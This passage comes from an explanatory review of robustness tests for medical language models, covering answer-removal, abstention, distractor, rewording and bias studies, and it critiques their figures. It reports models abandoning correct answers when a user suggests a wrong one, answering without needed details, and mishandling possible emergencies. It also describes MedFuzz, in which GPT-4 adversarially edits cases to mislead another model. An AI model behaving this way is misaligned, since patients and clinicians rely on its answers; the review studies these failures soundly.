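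Bedi and colleagues, at Stanford University, sampled 100 questions from MedQA and made the substitution in each. A clinician then checked whether "none of the other answers" was correct, and only 68 questions passed. The article does not give reasons for the other 32 failures, but an obvious possibility is that some distractors were still acceptable answers. Automatic substitution without a medical check could therefore leave many MedQA questions with a wrong or doubtful answer key.

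In March and April 2025 the team gave both versions of the 68 questions to six models. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were reasoning models, but the prompt asked all six to write a chain of thought before answering. The team argued that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the substitution leaves the clinical reasoning unchanged. The figures below come from the article's results table, except for the relative losses, which are calculated from its counts.

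| Model | Original | After NOTA substitution | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% (63/68) | 83.82% (57/68) | 8.82 | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 95.59% (65/68) | 79.41% (54/68) | 16.18 | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% (60/68) | 61.76% (42/68) | 26.47 | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% (63/68) | 58.82% (40/68) | 33.82 | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% (58/68) | 48.53% (33/68) | 36.76 | 43.1% |
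| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% (55/68) | 42.65% (29/68) | 38.24 | 47.3% |

All six scores fell, and Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. They recommend limiting clinical use to supporting roles under human oversight until models can handle unfamiliar situations. The sample is so small that each question accounts for about 1.5 points, and the confidence intervals around the drops are wide.

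A larger test gives almost the same result for one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B. Cocchieri and colleagues made a near-identical substitution in 1,259 MedQA questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 41.7%. Their prompt told the model to choose "none of the provided options" if it thought the others were wrong. Llama's large drop therefore can't be explained by the small sample of 68 questions or by a prompt that didn't allow it to reject the other options. They did not have a clinician check each altered question, but they had removed questions that make no sense without their options.

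The same model scored 83.1% on those questions when it had to answer in its own words, without options. It could usually produce the right answer, yet it often failed to conclude that the answer was missing from a list. A wrong choice after NOTA substitution therefore need not mean that the model doesn't know the answer. The result doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model might recall the answer's wording from the stem alone.

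### Conflicting figures for three models

The text and table of Bedi and colleagues' article assign the same three drops to different models. In the text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 33.82 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash 36.76 and GPT-4o 26.47. In the table, Claude lost 26.47, Gemini 33.82 and GPT-4o 36.76. The journal, *JAMA Network Open*, does not appear to have published a correction or a reply.

The table is the better source to quote because it gives the counts behind every drop, and the counts add up. Claude, for example, went from 60 correct answers to 42, a loss of 18. But the counts would still add up if a row had the wrong model's name on it. On MMLU, GPT-4o lost far fewer points than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fits the article's text better than its table. The order of the three middle models is therefore uncertain. The figures for DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B are the same in the text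 and the table.

The confusion spread to the press. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, used the figures in the study's text for GPT-4o and Claude, while The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* used those in the table. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* mistook the drop in correct answers for the total number wrong, reporting that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. The mistake is easy to make because the study's text describes the same numbers as questions that "were incorrect". According to the table, the models got 11, 35 and 39 of the altered questions wrong, respectively.

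### Why reasoning models lost least

In both studies, reasoning models lost less accuracy than most other models. Better medical knowledge does not fully explain this. In the MedQA test, DeepSeek-R1 and one standard model (Gemini 2.0 Flash, if the table is right) each answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly. After the substitution, DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 correctly and the standard model answered 40.

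The most likely reason is that these models check more before choosing an answer. Their training rewards long reasoning that reaches a correct result, and while reasoning, a model can propose an answer, find that it is not listed, and go back over the options. A standard model is more likely to choose the option that best fits the stem, which is always a distractor after NOTA substitution.

On MMLU, reasoning models had a further advantage because the prompt asked for only a letter. This gave the standard models little chance to reason first, while o3-mini reasons internally before it replies. Comparing DeepSeek-R1-70B with Llama-3-70B is still useful, because DeepSeek made its model by training a later Llama of the same size on reasoning written by the full R1. DeepSeek-R1-70B lost 12 points and Llama-3-70B lost 48. Bedi and colleagues removed much of the advantage by asking every model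 for a chain of thought, but the standard models still lost at least 26 points. Writing out steps is apparently not enough if the model has not learned to use them to check its answer.

The results for o3-mini by subject fit this account. Its kappa fell from 0.99 to 0.96 on high school mathematics, a drop of about 2 points in accuracy, and from 0.77 to 0.18 on human ageing, a drop of about 44 points. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and find that it is not among the options, but it cannot do that as easily when a question asks which of several general statements is true. Both subjects come from the same public benchmark, so contamination alone would not obviously produce this difference.

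All this is inferred from scores, since neither study analysed the models' written reasoning to see whether they rejected the distractors one by one, noticed that a remembered answer was missing, or did something else. The tested models are also old. The Decoder pointed out in 2025 that the MedQA test did not include GPT-5 Thinking or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer.

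### Percentage points and percentages

The two studies report losses on different scales. Sánchez Salido and colleagues give relative losses, so their 57% for MMLU is a share of the original score and corresponds to about 36 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues give percentage points but call them "relative accuracy drops". Their 38% for Llama-3.3-70B on MedQA corresponds to a relative loss of 47%, so comparing the 38% directly with the MMLU average of 57% exaggerates how much better the model did.

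The choice between points and relative loss matters most when the original scores are far apart. On MMLU, GPT-4o lost 26 points and Leniachat-Gemma-2B lost 29, but their relative losses were 31% and 91% because the smaller model started at only 32%. Similar relative losses can also hide a large gap in final scores. Llama-2-7B-Chat and o3-mini had relative losses of 28% and 27%, but the Llama model finished at 29%, barely above chance, and o3-mini at 65%.

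Neither scale corrects for guessing, and a weak model has few points to lose. A study should therefore report both the original and altered scores so that readers can calculate either kind of drop.

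## Adding wrong options and letting the model abstain

When a model picks a distractor after NOTA substitution, the score doesn't show why. Suppose "none of the other answers" replaces the statement about slow clotting in the cystic fibrosis question, and the model chooses blood vessels growing into the cornea. The model may have relied on memorising the answer that was removed, it may have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct, or it may tend to give a medical answer whatever the options are. On some questions, a remaining option may be medically defensible. Researchers have looked into this by changing the number of distractors and the way a model can abstain, which means declining to choose any of the listed medical answers.

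### Four explanations for a wrong choice

Memorisation has the weakest support as a general explanation, because models also lost about half their accuracy on the private Spanish exam. There is better evidence that models have learned to avoid "none". Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU and found that only 352 of its 14,042 questions (2.5%) already had a "none of the above" option. When that option replaced the correct answer, mean accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. They then trained Llama-3-8B on practice questions in which "none" was sometimes correct. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. This suggests that the model gained no knowledge and had probably been avoiding "none" before the training. But after training, its accuracy on questions where "none"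 was a wrong option fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so part of the improvement came from choosing "none" more often in general.

Models also fail when the list has no such option, so a habit of avoiding one option can't be the whole explanation. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, deleted the correct answer from MedQA questions and told models they could abstain. The models still chose a distractor 55% to 81% of the time. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) also announced a penalty for choosing an invalid option. On questions the models had solved reliably in their original form, GPT-5 still chose an invalid option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time.

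This tendency to answer also appears outside multiple-choice tests. Handler and colleagues used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. On 181 questions that lacked necessary details but showed no sign of danger, models answered without asking for more information 73% to 96% of the time. When the missing details concerned a possible emergency, they failed to respond with suitable caution in 5% to 36% of cases. The responses were graded by language models, which may be too lenient. In Afrasyab's study, all four language-model judges approved more responses than the stricter of two independent clinicians did.

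The remaining explanation is that the model's choice is medically defensible, such as a second-choice drug when the first choice isn't listed. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude questions where this could happen, including those whose options form a sequence, such as cannula sizes. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns exam writers against "none of the above" when a question calls for judgement and the options are not simply true or false. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models generally choose the least bad option, even when all are wrong.

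Defensible options do not explain all the failures either, because all six models in Bedi and colleagues' test lost accuracy on questions a clinician had checked.

### Human examinees

People also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42%. The models they tested lost about twice as many points, but on different questions, so the comparison does not show that models handle this option worse than students do.

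Exam writers have long known about the problem. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists "none of the above" among the flaws that can stop well-prepared students from showing what they know. But *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* describes a study of 20 college-level tests in which questions with this option were only slightly harder than average. Those questions may include some where "none of the above" was a distractor, which would partly hide how much harder questions are when it is the correct answer.

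A drop in accuracy after NOTA substitution therefore does not by itself show that a model reasons differently from a person. Knowing how many points doctors lose on the same altered MedQA questions would help, but neither Handler and colleagues nor Afrasyab tested doctors on them.

### The cost of each added distractor

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of distractors. It tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult real cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenges series, which ask "What would you do next?" Each model answered 1,200 questions from each source, except the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which answered 400. Each question appeared with one distractor, then two, and so on. One version included the correct answer, and another replaced it with "none of the above". The table shows the MedQA results when models gave only a letter.

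| Number of distractors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from blind guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| All 17 models, correct answer listed | 76.6% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 57.4% |
| All 17 models, "none" correct | 64.8% | 47.7% | 38.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2, correct answer listed | 95.5% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2, "none" correct | 92.0% | 79.8% | 74.0% | 65.0% |

When the correct answer was among the options, average accuracy fell by 19 points as the number of distractors rose from one to four. The guessing formula applied earlier to MedBullets accounts for 14 of those points, since it predicts a score of 62.6% with four distractors. The remaining five points suggest that some distractors mislead models that would otherwise have answered correctly.

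Adding distractors lowered accuracy more in the JAMA cases. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 90.0% with one distractor to 78.5% with three, below the 85% predicted by the guessing formula. These cases are harder than exam questions, and their wrong options may be closer to correct.

When "none" was correct, scores fell faster. Guo and colleagues interpret this as models increasingly avoiding abstention as the number of options grows. Most of the fall has a simpler explanation, which is that a model has to reject every distractor to choose "none". GPT-5.2 rejected a single MedQA distractor 92% of the time. If it rejected each of four distractors independently at that rate, it would choose "none" on 72% of questions (0.92⁴). It actually did so on 65%, so about 20 of the 27 points lost would be expected without any growing reluctance to abstain.

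### From "none of the above" to "I need assistance"

Guo and colleagues also replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On average, models chose "none of the above" most often, "I don't know" less often and "I need assistance" least. On the JAMA cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 51% of the time, "I don't know" about 25% and "I need assistance" about 20%. Even with only one distractor, the 17 models chose "I need assistance" 36% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance.

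All three options keep the model from giving a wrong medical answer, so Guo and colleagues count them as the same safe outcome. They suggest that models abstain less when the option gives them less authority. But the three options also differ in meaning. If a model has correctly ruled out every distractor, "I don't know" describes its position poorly, so some of the decline may come from the wording rather than a lack of caution. Small changes in wording matter even among versions of "none". In Tam and colleagues' test, a small Llama model was correct 32% of the time with "none of the above" and 13% with "answer not found".

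*Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information* describes a similar option in exams for medical students, where the tenth choice was always "I do not know, so would ask someone or seek a reference". This wording is more specific than "I need assistance" about what the student would do in practice.

In another version, Guo and colleagues offered both "none" and "I don't know". They told models to choose "none" if they could confidently rule out the other answers and "I don't know" if they were uncertain. Models chose "I don't know" on only 5% to 9% of questions on average and picked distractors on 52% to 71%. For several models, adding "I don't know" increased the share of wrong choices. The effect on GPT-5.2 was small and inconsistent. Without a chain of thought, its wrong choices fell by 2 points on MedQA and rose by 3 on the JAMA cases. With 400 questions per test,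 changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

### The humility deficit and model size

Guo and colleagues define the humility deficit as a model's accuracy when the correct answer is listed minus its abstention rate when that answer is missing. A model that chooses the correct answer 70% of the time when it is listed, and "none" 30% of the time when it is missing, has a deficit of 40 points. They report that the deficit grows with model size. The table gives results for the JAMA cases with three distractors, and its deficits are calculated from the published rates. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

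| Model | Accuracy, answer listed | "None" chosen, answer missing | Humility deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
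| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

The deficit grew in the Gemma and Llama families, but it barely changed in Qwen-3 and was smaller for GPT-5.2 than for the older GPT-4o. It is also a misleading measure of humility in weak models. Llama-3.2 1B has almost no deficit because it scores about as well as blind guessing on both versions.

The deficit can grow even when a model abstains more. The larger Gemma and Qwen-3 models chose "none" more often than the smaller ones, but in Gemma accuracy rose faster. Llama-3.1 is the clearest case of a larger model abstaining less, with the 70B model choosing "none" 11 points less often than the 8B model. Guo and colleagues write in their discussion that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in their results it had the highest on the JAMA cases. The data support the narrower conclusion that a high score on ordinary questions overstates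 how well a model notices a missing answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that accurate models often fail to abstain when uncertain.

Asking for a chain of thought reduced the deficit slightly. With three distractors, it raised the average rate of choosing "none" by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. When the correct answer was listed, average accuracy changed by less than a point on the two exam benchmarks and fell by 2 points on the JAMA cases.

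The models differed widely around these averages. On MedQA, a chain of thought raised the rate of choosing "none" by 20 points for Qwen-3 4B and lowered it by 25 for Llama-3.1 8B. Some of the accuracy results look like technical faults. Qwen-3 8B lost 30 points of accuracy on MedQA with a chain of thought, although the 4B and 14B versions both gained. GPT-5.2 lost 11.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the high MedQA scores of other models that reason before answering. Guo and colleagues extracted the answers with a pattern-matching program and report almost no failures, but such a program can extract the wrong letter without registering a failure.

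### Wrong choices on 55% to 81% of questions, or 6% to 18%

Handler and colleagues and Afrasyab both removed the correct answer from MedQA questions, and they got very different results.

| | Handler and colleagues | Afrasyab |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| How the model abstains | Leaves the choice empty | Chooses "None of the other answers is correct" |
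| Distractors left | 4 | 3 |
| Questions | 250 altered, mixed with 250 intact | 100 altered |
| Wrong choices | 55–81% | 6–18% |

Newer models explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Claude Opus 4.7 made a wrong choice on 81% of the altered questions in one study, and its successor, Opus 4.8, did so on 18% in the other. A single release is unlikely to have made that much difference. Recent models can still do badly in other formats. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) includes a test in which several questions share one pool of answers and some of the correct answers are missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the eleven models, but it answered 54% of the unanswerable questions on a medical benchmark with images.

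The most important difference in design is probably how a model abstains. Afrasyab listed "none" as an ordinary option, chosen with a single letter, and stated in the prompt that one option indicated a missing answer or a lack of information. Handler and colleagues' models had to reject the whole list and return an empty choice, which exams rarely ask for. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* compared listing "none" as an option with permitting abstention in the instructions. On the same questions, the two formats gave different abstention rates for every model.

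The wording of the permission to abstain also matters. Handler and colleagues repeated their test with an added safety rule that models should abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The mean rate of wrong choices fell from 71% to 47%, and Grok 3's fell from 75% to 29%.

GPT-5.2's results in *CLEAR* suggest that the extra distractor had a smaller effect. The model chose "none" on 74% of MedQA questions with three distractors and on 65% with four. Reasoning settings may matter more. Afrasyab ran Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and set GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to high reasoning effort. Handler and colleagues report a limit of 5,000 output tokens but no reasoning setting. Their answer format put the choice before the rationale, so a model that did not reason internally may have committed to an option before explaining it.

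Mixing altered and intact questions should not change a model's answers if it sees each question separately. But mixing them does limit what the prompt can reveal, because the same instructions have to suit both kinds. Afrasyab added the hint about a missing answer only in the tests that removed information, and describes the results as close to a best case for the models.

The low rates also depended on the benchmark. The four models Afrasyab tested made wrong choices 8% to 16% of the time on 300 MedQA questions, and 25% to 41% of the time on 200 MedMCQA questions with the same prompt and "none" option. The models were also less accurate on the original MedMCQA questions, but only by about 5 to 13 points. MedMCQA's short stems may give a model too little information to rule out the other options, or more of those options may be defensible.

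### How far unsound questions could inflate the rate

Handler and colleagues do not describe any clinical review of the altered questions. Some probably still had a defensible answer, since a clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered MedQA questions in Bedi and colleagues' sample. If the same share of Handler and colleagues' questions were unsound, their results would overstate how often models make genuine mistakes.

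Unsound questions would inflate the reported rate of wrong choices most if the model chose an option on every one of them. In that case, its rate on the sound questions would be (*R* − *u*)/(1 − *u*), where *R* is the reported rate and *u* is the share of unsound questions. The last column of the table uses *u* = 0.32.

| Model | Reported rate | With the safety rule | Lowest rate on sound questions, without the safety rule |
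|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 72% |

The reported rates could therefore be 9 to 21 points too high. They would not be overstated if models chose an option equally often on sound and unsound questions. The estimate of *u* comes from only 100 questions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 23% to 42%. Handler and colleagues also left one more distractor in each question, which gives more room for a defensible answer.

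Afrasyab's results suggest that the true overstatement is well below the maximum. That study doesn't describe a clinical review either, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash chose a medical option on only 8% of 300 altered questions. If a third of those questions were unsound, the model must have chosen "none" on most of the unsound ones too. A model can apparently choose a clear "none" option over a defensible distractor, so unsound questions alone cannot explain rates of 55% to 81%.

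### Offering "none" when the correct answer is listed

A model that chooses "none" whenever it is confused will do well on any test where "none" is always correct. A program that always chose "none" would have made no mistakes on Afrasyab's answer-removal test. *CLEAR* has the same weakness. With three distractors on MedQA, Llama-3.1 8B found the correct answer on 62% of questions when it was present and chose "none" on 78% when it was missing. The 78% may reflect an ability to reject wrong answers or just a tendency to choose "none".

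To find out whether a model can tell when the correct answer is missing, a test also has to offer "none" on questions where the correct answer is still listed. It can then measure how often the model chooses "none" when the answer is missing and how often it does so when the answer is listed. Both rates are 100% for a model that always picks "none". A model that can tell whether the answer is missing has a high first rate and a low second one.

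In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a non-medical benchmark. Models read a description of a person's beliefs, wishes and feelings and choose the conversation that would follow. In one version, the researchers changed the description so that no listed conversation fitted and "none" was correct. In the other, they kept the original description and added "none" as a fifth option. Each version had 100 questions from each of three kinds of conversation, and the table gives the range across the three.

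| Model | "None" chosen when correct | "None" chosen when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93–99% | 0–4% |
| GPT-5 | 62–87% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53–76% | 0% |
| Mistral 24B | 81–98% | 0–1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73–86% | 4–11% |

None of the five models chose "none" indiscriminately. Mistral Nemo is the most informative case because it rarely chose "none", even though it found the correct conversation on only 5% to 14% of the original questions. Yadav and colleagues had designed the distractors to resemble the correct conversation, so a model that could not identify the right answer had a plausible wrong one to choose instead. Medical distractors may be less plausible, so the control would need repeating on medical questions.

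In a similar test on MMLU, Tam and colleagues replaced a random distractor with "none of the above". Mean accuracy fell from 73.8% to 67.4%. If models had ignored "none", accuracy should have risen, since they had one fewer real distractor. They must sometimes have chosen "none" wrongly, though far less often than they missed it when it was correct.

Handler and colleagues' 250 intact questions serve the same purpose for MedQA, because a model that abstains too readily loses accuracy on them. For four of the five models, the safety rule lowered accuracy on intact questions by 1 point on average across MedQA and a second benchmark, AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. Grok 3 lost more, so part of its fall from 75% to 29% came from abstaining more often even when the correct answer was available.

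## Rewording the question or altering the patient case

Some tests edit the stem, which option reordering and NOTA substitution leave unchanged. The edits range from a single typing error to a new diagnosis. The table lists them from smallest to largest, with most examples based on the cystic fibrosis question.

| Change | Example | What a sound reasoner does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
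| Typing errors or paraphrase | "Chronic bronchitis" becomes "chronic bronchits" or "a long-standing cough with phlegm" | Keeps the answer | The model depends on the exact wording |
| Brand name for generic name | "Atenolol" becomes "Tenormin" | Keeps the answer | The model doesn't connect the names, or it relied on a cue in the generic one |
| Irrelevant detail | "Her neighbour eats raw eggs" | Keeps the answer | The model treats every detail as a clue |
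| Misleading suggestion | "A colleague expects her to become confused" | Keeps the answer, because the case doesn't support the colleague | The model trusts the suggestion over the findings |
| Answer-changing edit | Cystic fibrosis becomes biotinidase deficiency | Switches to the option about raw eggs | The model recalled the old answer or overlooked the edit |

### Typing errors and paraphrase

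Typing errors seldom change scores much. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) tested GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about medical documents, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and superfluous parts of an answer. Typing errors changed none of the scores on drug labels. On clinical trials, Llama's score fell by 0.06 and the other three changed by at most 0.01. Paraphrasing had larger effects. Gemini's score rose by 0.15 on clinical guidelines, while o1's fell by 0.085 on drug labels. Memorised wording would explain the losses but not the gains, which must have another cause, such as chance or a clearer question.

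In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) damaged the text far more heavily. They added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike ("inn" for "in") and deleted words, at rates of up to 50%. A GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT (an older, smaller medical model) judged the mood of tweets or sorted medical abstracts by disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. Of 270 results, 151 (56%) improved or fell by less than 5%, 104 fell by 5% to 50%, and 15 fell by more than half.

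The 270 results are not independent, because they come from 72 combinations of model, task and alteration, each scored on three or four measures. Deleting words harmed performance the most, which is expected because even a perfect reader does worse when half the words are missing. The study shows that models tolerate messy text, but it reveals little about MedQA because none of the tasks used exam questions. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) found that minor rewording lowered accuracy on medical questions, but the models it tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, were years old by then.

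*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on exam questions with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The pilot used 949 diagnostic questions from MedQA and 921 from MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark. The model did not see the answer options, and another language model graded its replies. With the options shown, its MedQA score rose from 59.9% to 82.1%. The "changed" columns give the share of questions on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

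| Change to the question | MedQA accuracy | MedQA changed | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | – | 19.3% | – |
| Retold in the first person | 59.6% | 15.2% | 18.8% | 13.1% |
| Urgent, anxious sentence added | 58.7% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 13.4% |
| Misleading belief added | 49.2% | 31.6% | 16.4% | 24.7% |
| Test results removed | 51.3% | 14.6% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
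| Symptom history removed | 38.0% | 27.3% | 16.7% | 10.6% |

Retelling the case in the first person lowered accuracy on MedQA by only 0.3 points, although correctness changed on 15.2% of the questions. About 7.5% of answers went from wrong to right, and about 7.8% went from right to wrong.

Much of this change in correctness was probably random. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its answers vary from run to run, and the published table doesn't include results for repeating the unedited question. On MedXpertQA, an anxious tone changed correctness more often than removing the test results did. Tone is unlikely to matter more than missing evidence, so repeating the unedited question may well have changed as many answers.

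### Brand names for generic names

Patients may know a drug only by its brand name, such as Tenormin for atenolol. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions, and two physicians reviewed the edited questions. Accuracy on this test set, RABBITS, fell by about 4 points on average. Llama-3-70B, one of the more accurate open models, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models could match over 97% of the brand and generic names when asked directly, so unfamiliar names alone do not explain their errors.

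Gallifant and colleagues suspected that models had memorised test questions, because text from 99% of MedQA's test questions appeared in a public collection of training data. The figure for MedMCQA was only 34%, yet accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, which is the opposite of what one would expect from memorisation.

The generic names may instead give models a shortcut to the drug's class. Drugs whose names end in "-olol", such as atenolol, are usually beta blockers, but atenolol's brand name, "Tenormin", lacks that ending. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes this shortcut in Olmo 3, a model with public training data. For 12% to 18% of the drugs tested, Olmo 3's answers seemed to depend on part of the name, and for another 51% to 59%, the model showed little knowledge of the drug. Swapping in a brand name removes the cue, so accuracy can drop even if the model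 has never seen the question.

### Irrelevant details

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) added one irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question. Some of these sentences used a medical term in a non-medical sense, and others described a medical problem in someone other than the patient. One question describes a drowsy man who smells of alcohol and has slurred speech. The added sentence mentions that his aunt's friend carries candy for her low blood sugar. GPT-4o cited the candy and wrongly diagnosed the man with low blood sugar.

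Accuracy fell by 1 to 18 points, depending on the model. Proprietary models lost just under 4 points on average, and open models lost 9 to 11. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the most robust. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

Each of these sentences borrows a term from one of the wrong options, so it can steer a model toward that option. When one stem mentioned a novel with a plot as twisted as "a single-stranded DNA", GPT-4o called the remark a hint and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, while noting that this virus doesn't usually cause the patient's symptoms. A student trained on exam questions might make the same mistake, because most details in an exam have a purpose. Extra text can also lower accuracy when it isn't designed to mislead. When Vishwanath and colleagues added relevant passages from a medical textbook, most models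 lost accuracy, by up to 10.3 points.

A patient's race and sex can also be irrelevant details, although they sometimes bear on the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each of 150 MedQA questions. They tested six combinations of race and sex on six models, including GPT-4o mini, MiniMax M2.5 and MedGemma 27B. The answers with and without the phrase differed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

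That figure is weak evidence of bias. The prefix sometimes contradicted the case, as when "a 45-year-old white male" was described as a 25-year-old woman in the same sentence. The medical models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed even without a prefix. In addition, the overall rate is given as 20.3%, but the rates for the six models average 36%. These two numbers should match because every model answered the same number of questions.

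In *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 added patient characteristics meant to draw another model towards a wrong option. It had up to five attempts per question, and used the target model's earlier answers and reasoning to choose the details. In one question, a boy's blood smear showed the curved cells of sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added that his parents came from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited variant, is common, and the target model switched to that answer. Ancestry does affect the odds, so the added detail isn't wholly irrelevant, but the smear should still decide the answer.

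GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near the average human score of 76.6% even after five attack attempts. For a few successful attacks, Ness and colleagues also wrote 30 harmless edits of the same length and sentence structure as controls, and checked whether these changed the model's answer as much as the attack did. Only one attack clearly stood out from its controls, so some of the others may have worked just because they changed the text.

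### Misleading suggestions

For BiasMedQA, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, added one of seven sentences openly suggesting a wrong answer to each of 1,273 MedQA questions. One sentence claimed that doctors most often diagnose the wrong answer in such cases, and another that the patient was convinced of it. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72.7% by about 5 points on average, and GPT-3.5's fell from 49.7% by about 18. Across the six models, the sentence that lowered accuracy most claimed that most colleagues favoured the wrong answer.

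In a clinic, a colleague's opinion is evidence, so it can be rational for a model to give it some weight. A sound reasoner would still reject that opinion when the findings clearly support another answer, as they usually do in an exam question.

In a pilot by Li and colleagues, adding a user's belief that contradicted GPT-4.1-mini's usual answer lowered its accuracy on MedQA by 10.7 points. Correctness changed on 31.6% of questions, so about 21% went from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right. The changes from wrong to right may have occurred because the user's belief happened to be correct or because it prompted the model to reconsider.

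By this calculation, the model abandoned about 35% of its originally correct answers on MedQA and 72% on the harder MedXpertQA. When the case was retold in the first person, which should have no effect, it abandoned 13% and 35%. The misleading belief therefore led the model to abandon more correct answers than background variation would explain. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) tests a related weakness by challenging the model only after it has answered a MedQA question.

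### Why changing the correct answer is a stronger test

A model that has memorized the answer "slow clotting" can pass every test described so far, because that answer stays correct in all of them. An edit that changes the correct answer makes the memorized one wrong, and the size of the effect can be calculated.

Suppose a model answers a share *m* of the questions from memory and works out the rest with accuracy *r*. Its score on the original benchmark is *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*, which is 89.5% when *m* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.85. If the model still recognises the questions after an edit that preserves the answers, its score stays the same. An edit that changes the answers makes every remembered answer wrong, so the score falls by *m* to (1 − *m*)*r*, or 59.5%.

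The drop in accuracy may only mean that the edit made the questions harder, so how often the model chooses the old answer is better evidence of memorisation. If a model without any memorised answers also scored 59.5% on the edited questions, and its mistakes were spread evenly over three wrong options, it would choose the old answer 13.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the model with memorised answers.

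Mistakes won't be spread evenly across the wrong options. The edited case still resembles the old one, so a model that misses the change will favour the old answer even if it hasn't memorised the question. Researchers can estimate this effect by making similar edits to new questions, which the model cannot have memorised.

### Asking models to write the edit

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues had each model write its own edits to change a question's correct answer. The model answered a MedQA question and then received a different option as a target. It had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and then answer the new version. An attempt was valid if the model's answer changed to the target and the edit was small and plausible.

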